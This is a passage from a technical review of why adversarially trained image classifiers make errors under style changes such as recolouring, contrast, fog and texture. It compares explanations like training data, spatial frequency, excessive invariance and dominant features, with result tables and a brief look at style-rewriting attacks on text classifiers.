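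Training against learned style changes helped with hue shifts but did little for faint pixel patterns, because the learned styles overlap with hue shifts and hardly at all with those patterns.

### Whether pixel and style robustness compete

One kind of robustness can transfer poorly to another without damaging it. The last row of the perceptual-training table is a better test of damage, because that network trained on two pixel attacks, recolouring, and small distortions of position together. Its accuracy under recolouring, 64.8%, matched that of the network trained on recolouring alone, so learning to resist pixel attacks didn't weaken its resistance to recolouring. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 39.9%, compared with 49.0% after ℓ∞ training alone, and the two networks had the same clean accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how much of this 9-point drop came from training on recolouring,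 because the network was also learning to resist distortions.

Dai and colleagues' results also show no fixed trade-off between accuracy under recolouring and accuracy under pixel attacks. Adding their penalty to AlexNet-based perceptual training with a small distance limit raised accuracy under recolouring from 60.8% to 80.5% and lowered accuracy under the pixel attack from 38.8% to 31.4%. With the limit doubled, adding the penalty raised both slightly. Adding it to recolour training raised the share of pictures classified correctly under both recolouring and a 4/255 pixel attack from 5.4% to 26.8%.

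These results all concern bounded recolouring, which overlaps with pixel changes, so robustness to both is easier to achieve together. For larger style changes, the best evidence is Shapira and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, where adding pixel training to style training left accuracy under visible edits almost unchanged. This is more consistent with the two kinds of robustness being mostly independent than with a trade-off between them.

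A real conflict is more likely with contrast, since pixel training teaches a network to ignore differences as small as those that remain in a faded picture. But pixel training requires labels to stay the same under small changes to ordinary photographs, while contrast robustness requires correct labels on faded ones, so a classifier that first stretched every picture to full contrast could in principle satisfy both. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports that its networks handled contrast changes well. Despite the title, its method is a form of pixel training, because it uses the style of another picture to choose a perturbation but changes no pixel value by more than 8 levels.

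On this evidence, the style errors of robust networks seem more likely to come from a lack of style changes in their training than from pixel robustness itself. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers took a pixel-trained network that fails on strong hue and contrast changes, continued its pixel training with those changes included, and measured its robustness to both pixel and style changes before and after.

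## Competing explanations of style sensitivity

The training experiments suggest that many style errors come from gaps in a robust model's training, either in the attacks or in the photographs used. Under the linear theory, adversarial training itself reallocates weight to visible features, including stylistic ones. Other researchers point to image frequencies, changes that robust models wrongly ignore, a few dominant pixels, or lower accuracy. Most of these explanations are compatible, and different style changes may have different causes. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the other explanations and reallocation predict different results.

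### Changes outside the threat model

Adversarial training rewards a stable answer only within the budget, and most recolourings lie far outside it.

Protection can drop sharply once changes exceed the training budget. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A network trained against changes of up to 0.3 has very little robustness to changes of 0.4. Xu and colleagues similarly concluded from their style attack that pixel-based defences can hardly make a model robust to style changes.

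If missing protection fully explained style sensitivity, robust models would do about as badly as standard ones on large style changes. Reallocation predicts that they do worse, at least where style predicts the label. Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack fits the first prediction, since it lowered the accuracy of the standard and robust ImageNet models by about the same number of points. Shapira and colleagues' BoundStyle attack also fits it, since pixel training made almost no difference against that attack.

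The pixel budget marks the limit of protection less clearly for recolouring, since adversarial training on pixel changes gave partial protection against ReColorAdv, whose colour changes can exceed that budget.

The threat-model explanation can't account for cases where robust models do much worse than standard ones, as in Gavrikov and colleagues' contrast test. Standard models have no protection either, so adversarial training must have done some harm in those cases.

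### Too little style variation in the training data

Colour helps a classifier recognise frogs if nearly every frog in the training set is green. If nearly every photograph has normal contrast, training does not penalise a classifier for failing on faded pictures. Both problems affect standard and robust models. If either causes style sensitivity, changing the training pictures should reduce it, even without adversarial attacks.

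Hosseini and Poovendran's random recolouring did this for hue. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested a broader kind of variation on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test pictures with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. They trained a network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing the operations that adjust brightness and contrast. Its accuracy was 95.3% on pictures with altered contrast and 94.6% on pictures with fog, compared with 82.3% and 90.0% for a standard network. The network was not trained directly on contrast adjustments, although the remaining operations may still have altered contrast indirectly.

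Training on varied kinds of damage doesn't always help as much with a new kind. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on every available kind of damage except the one they tested. This raised accuracy on altered contrast to 90.2% but left accuracy in fog almost unchanged at 90.6%, even though the training pictures for the fog test included some with altered contrast.

The main objection to the data explanation is that matched standard and robust models are trained on the same photographs, so the data alone can't explain a difference between them. But the data can interact with the training method. In the linear theory, adversarial training increases reliance on a spurious feature only if the training data link it to the core feature. For colour, the data explanation therefore partly describes a condition for reallocation rather than a competing cause.

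Contrast is a better case for telling the explanations apart. A photograph's overall contrast is probably a poor guide to its content, so relying more on it would help a model little in training. The robust models' failure on faded pictures is therefore unlikely to be caused by a shift toward a predictive style cue.

### Style in text classifiers

Text classifiers are also sensitive to style, and the evidence so far bears more on the threat model and the training data than on reallocation. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a language model to rewrite sentences in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, tweets, Romantic poetry or song lyrics. They tried up to 50 versions of each sentence, stopping if the classifier's answer changed. They targeted BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, three pretrained language models adapted to each task.

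| Task | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| News topic | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |

These success rates are probably inflated. Three annotators checked 200 of the rewritten sentiment examples, and by majority vote only 49.5% kept the original sentiment. The true success rate on sentiment is therefore closer to 45% to 48%. When a rewrite did not keep the original sentiment, a classifier that changed its answer may have been right, since there are only two possible labels. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also raises the concern that rewriting can change a sentence's true label.

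Qi and colleagues suspect that the rates are lower for hate speech because abusive words dominate the classifier's decision and are hard to paraphrase away. If so, a strong core feature that remains after paraphrasing protects a classifier from changes of style.

Research on robust text classifiers usually assumes an attacker who changes only individual words. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers that are provably robust when an attacker replaces any number of words with similar ones. On film reviews, their classifier kept 75% accuracy under such attacks, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly altered examples. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports gains against TextFooler and TextBugger, which replace or misspell words. Rewriting a review in biblical English also changes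 its word order and sentence structure, which these threat models don't cover.

Qi and colleagues' classifiers were not trained to resist word changes, so their results can't show whether that robustness makes a classifier more sensitive to style. To test this, researchers could run the style attack on Jia and colleagues' models and on matched standard ones. The threat-model explanation predicts similar results for both, whereas the reallocation explanation predicts more errors from the robust models if the remaining weight moves to style.

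Some evidence suggests that training on restyled text helps. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) tested a network that infers facts about authors from their writing, a task in which style is the signal rather than a distraction. Training the network on imitated styles mostly undid the imitations' effect. The exception was a method that produced a very wide range of paraphrases, perhaps because no single pattern was common enough for the network to learn. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found that language models are more sensitive to styles that were common in their tuning data.

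### A shift towards low spatial frequencies

Yin and colleagues used spatial frequency to explain failures in fog and altered contrast before Gavrikov and colleagues used it to explain the shift from texture to shape. Yin and colleagues treat a picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. Fog and altered contrast mostly change the coarse patterns, so they should cause more errors in a network that has learned to ignore the fine ones.

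Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate for each frequency. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the coarsest waves. The robust network was much less sensitive to fine waves but slightly more sensitive to the coarsest ones. With random noise made only of very coarse waves, the standard network's error rate was less than half the robust network's.

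They also compared networks on CIFAR-10-C. One trained on pictures with random pixel noise, and another trained in the ordinary way but had a filter in front of it that removed fine detail from every picture. The columns for damaged pictures show accuracy averaged over five strengths of damage.

| Training | Unaltered | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Gaussian blur | Shot noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
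| Standard | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| Random noise | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.4% | 79.1% | 92.3% |
| Fine detail removed | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 74.5% |

The last row is the best evidence for the frequency explanation because it involves no attacker. Removing fine detail alone increased the accuracy loss from 6 points to 10 in fog and from 14 to 23 under altered contrast. On ImageNet, removing the lowest frequencies instead raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under altered contrast.

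The adversarially trained network's results on fog fit the explanation well, but its results on contrast don't. Altered contrast lowered its accuracy by 10 points, compared with 14 for the standard network. Yin and colleagues also quote a much larger effect from earlier work by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training cut accuracy at the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. Yin and colleagues' own results are averaged over five strengths, which could hide part of such a drop. But the standard networks evidently differed too, since Ford and colleagues' scored higher on the strongest change than Yin and colleagues' did on average.

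Brightness is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the explanation. Making a picture brighter shifts most pixels in the same direction, which is about as coarse as a change can be, yet the robust network lost only 0.2 points. Yin and colleagues found a second exception when they trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to coarse waves but worse in real fog, with accuracy in the thickest fog falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that coarse waves are harder to ignore than fine ones because they contain most of the information in natural pictures.

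Both exceptions make sense if robust networks fail on faded pictures because they have learned to ignore small differences between neighbouring areas. Fog shrinks these differences, while brightening mostly leaves them unchanged. A network trained on fog-like noise learns to ignore large, faint patches like those real fog leaves. On this reading, robust networks fail in fog because of the size of the differences as well as their frequency.

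The frequency explanation and reallocation make different predictions about texture. Elephant skin is visible and predicts the label, so under reallocation a network should use it more. Under the frequency explanation, the network becomes less sensitive to fine detail, so it should use the skin less. Results on the repainted pictures favour the frequency explanation's prediction for most convolutional networks.

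The two explanations can agree about colour. Yin and colleagues found that ImageNet networks could exceed 30% accuracy on pictures reduced to little more than blobs of colour, so low spatial frequencies carry useful colour information. A network that depends more on those frequencies might also depend more on colour.

Later work by Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, suggests that no single shift applies to every network. They computed how strongly a model's output responds to each pixel and split that response into frequencies. The frequencies the models were sensitive to depended on the dataset, architecture and training method. This may help explain why Gavrikov and colleagues' robust transformer did worse on stylised pictures while their convolutional networks did better.

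### Ignoring changes that do alter the label

A classifier makes a style error when its answer changes even though the object stays the same. Excessive invariance is the opposite failure, in which the classifier's answer does not change when the object changes enough that people would label it differently.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so this step removes most small changes and makes the classifier very robust. But it would also remove strokes with a grey value of 0.4 that make a 1 look like a 4 to people, leaving the classifier with the same picture of a 1 as before.

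Tramèr and colleagues looked for such changes automatically. For each digit, they searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then made the original more like that image, within a limit on the size of the change. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The last two columns show how often each network agreed with people on the successful images.

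| Permitted change | People gave a new label | Standard network agreed | Robust network (ℓ∞, 0.3) agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Each attack had only 100 images, so each agreement figure is based on a few dozen images. The difference is still large and goes in the same direction in every row. Agreement also fell as Tramèr and colleagues increased the training budget.

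Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent this failure. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network guaranteed to give at least 87% of digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4. On their 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. People had given 37 of the digits a new label, so those digits account for almost all of the disagreement. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, agreement was 12%.

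Greater invariance should make a model less sensitive to style if the changes it ignores are stylistic. Invariance causes style errors only when the model also ignores information needed to classify the image, such as the outline of a frog in a faded photograph. Greater invariance is therefore a plausible cause of the contrast failures, but it is a poor explanation of why a hue shift changes the model's answer, because the shift leaves strong outlines in place.

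Tramèr and colleagues' theory is more closely connected to style. In a simplified version of their example, the true feature is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. A second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 99% of the training examples, but only because of how people happened to collect the data. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 can reverse the sign of the true feature but not the accidental one. Adversarial training then favours a classifier that uses only the accidental feature.

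Their example of an accidental feature in MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which is fairly predictive of the digit 8 and hard for an attacker to change. The amount of ink in a digit is closer to style than to shape. Here the classifier ignores the true feature and uses the accidental one, which causes both excessive invariance and reliance on style. This is a form of reallocation, and it should appear once the budget is large enough to erase the true feature.

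It is unclear whether the usual budgets for photographs are that large. A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is about 76 levels out of 255, almost ten times the usual 8 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25 levels, about three times the usual budget, can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. However, on MNIST they found some increase in vulnerability even with training budgets below 0.1, which rarely give people a reason to change the label.

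Standard networks also ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run in reverse, from output to image. They kept the part of its output that determines the label, replaced the rest with values from a different photograph, and ran the classifier in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A gradient search found images with the same mismatch for a standard ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which does not reward using more evidence once the network can predict the label. Adversarial training may therefore worsen an existing problem instead of creating it.

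### A few dominant features

In *Inequality phenomenon in ℓ∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that a robust model's decision depends too heavily on a few features, so a change that happens to affect those features can do a lot of damage. This fits the comparison between ℓ∞ training and the Lasso, which sets many weights to zero.

To measure the inequality, researchers first estimate how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's answer. They then calculate the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the sizes of n contributions in increasing order, a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, it is

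$$G=\frac{1}{n}\left(n+1-2\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n+1-i)\,a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i}\right)$$

If four pixels each contribute 1, the index is 0. If they contribute 1, 1, 1 and 5, it is 0.375, and if they contribute 0, 0, 0 and 4, it is 0.75, the maximum for four pixels. On Tiny ImageNet, the average index was 0.50 for a standard ResNet-18 and 0.58 for an ℓ∞-trained one, so the robust network's decisions were somewhat more concentrated.

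Duan and colleagues found that the inequality grows with the training budget. To test whether it matters, they added noise to the most important pixels or covered them up, which easily fooled ℓ∞-trained models. In similar tests on 100 ImageNet classes, covering the important pixels in black, grey or white made a standard ResNet-18 misclassify 8% to 18% of pictures and a robust one 11% to 41%.

One remedy is input gradient distillation. The input gradient measures how strongly the network's answer responds to each pixel. During adversarial training, an extra loss term encourages this gradient to point in a similar direction to that of a standard network, whose decisions draw on more pixels. At the strongest setting, this reduced the robust ResNet-18's error rates on covered pictures from a range of 11–41% to 5–24%, while largely preserving its resistance to pixel attacks.

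That improvement suggests that concentration contributes to the errors, although the extra term could also change other aspects of what the network learns. On CIFAR-100, which has smaller images, the robust network generally withstood covering better than the standard one, even though its decisions were more concentrated. Concentration alone is therefore not enough to make a robust network more fragile than a standard one.

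*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) treats reliance on fewer features as an advantage, because it makes a classifier's decisions easier to explain. On handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and two tabular datasets, adversarial training concentrated the contributions in fewer features, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy.

More recent measurements show that the result depends on what researchers count. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found that as contribution maps became coarser, the Gini index of the image model CLIP stayed fairly stable, while that of robust versions of CLIP changed more. A comparison at one resolution may therefore not hold at another. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested language models on completing a sentence with the right name. An adversarially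 trained model needed 276 internal features to account for 90% of the measured influence on its answer, compared with 343 for a standard one. But it had fewer active features, so the shares of active features needed were similar, at 23% and 21%.

Dominance predicts that damage to a few places in a picture will hurt ℓ∞-trained models most. Reallocation predicts that ℓ2 training will have larger effects unless the style feature is large in scale. The ℓ2 networks generally did worse on Malik and colleagues' coloured backgrounds, which supports reallocation on this point. Tests that add noise to pixels or cover them also don't show what the important pixels contained. Those pixels could show a frog's eye, its outline or a patch of green skin, and dominance would explain style sensitivity only if they showed the skin.

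### Lower accuracy and smaller margins

Robust models are usually less accurate to begin with, and they tend to be less confident even when they are correct. On 100 ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-18 averaged 97% confidence in its correct answers, while a robust one averaged 77%. The same style change can therefore cause more errors in the robust model, as happened with the toy frog classifier when it lost its hidden weight.

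Counting only pictures that a model initially classified correctly helps control for differences in accuracy between models, but not for differences in confidence. Comparing models class by class may also help. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that a robust ResNet-18 scored 93% on cars but only 65% on cats, a gap that standard networks don't show. If a recolouring test contains many cats, the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy we should expect on that test.

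Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation better for altered contrast than for fog. With altered contrast, the robust network kept 88% of its original accuracy and the standard one 85%, so the robust network's lower score on those pictures could come entirely from its lower original accuracy. In fog, the robust network kept 83% and the standard one 93%, a substantial difference that lower original accuracy doesn't explain.

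The robust network in Yin and colleagues' tests did far better than the standard one with noise and blur. This is evidence against general weakness as the main cause, which would make robust models worse under almost every kind of change. It isn't decisive, because adversarial training prepares a network for changes in fine detail and could hide its smaller margins there. The network trained on random noise is a clearer counterexample, because it kept 93.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures but scored only 57.0% with altered contrast. A network can therefore be very weak to one style change without losing much ordinary accuracy.

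The most direct control is a deliberately undertrained standard network. If lower accuracy explains the robust network's extra errors, the undertrained network should make them too, but if reallocation explains them, only the robust network should. Zhang and Zhu used this control for texture, but it is missing from the comparisons in which robust models do worse with colour, contrast or backgrounds. Ideally, the undertrained network would match the robust network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

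### Predictions and observations

The table compares each explanation with reallocation of weight to visible features.

| Explanation | Prediction that differs from reallocation | Observations for it | Observations against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes outside the threat model | Robust and standard models do equally badly on large style changes | Hue attacks cost both ImageNet models about 25 points; pixel training made little difference to BoundStyle | Robust models do much worse on altered contrast and coloured backgrounds |
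| Training data | More varied pictures reduce sensitivity without any change to the attack budget | Random recolouring helped against hue attacks; AutoAugment helped with fog and contrast | Models with the same training pictures differ; training on fog-like noise made fog worse |
| Low spatial frequencies | Coarse changes do more damage, while fine texture matters less even when visible | Robust models do worse in fog; removing fine detail has a similar effect; most robust convolutional networks handle repainting better | Brightness has little effect; the robust transformer did worse on stylised pictures |
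| Excessive invariance | The answer stays the same when the true label changes | Robust digit classifiers miss changes that people notice | The clearest results use very large budgets; standard networks show the failure too |
| Dominant features | Damage to a few important pixels hurts ℓ∞-trained models most | Covering those pixels causes more errors on ImageNet pictures; gradient distillation reduces them | The pattern reverses on CIFAR-100; ℓ2 models do worse on coloured backgrounds |
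| Lower accuracy | Equally weak standard models make the same extra errors | Robust models are less confident; lower starting accuracy accounts for the CIFAR-10-C contrast gap | A noise-trained network with high ordinary accuracy still fails on contrast; the fog gap remains after adjustment |
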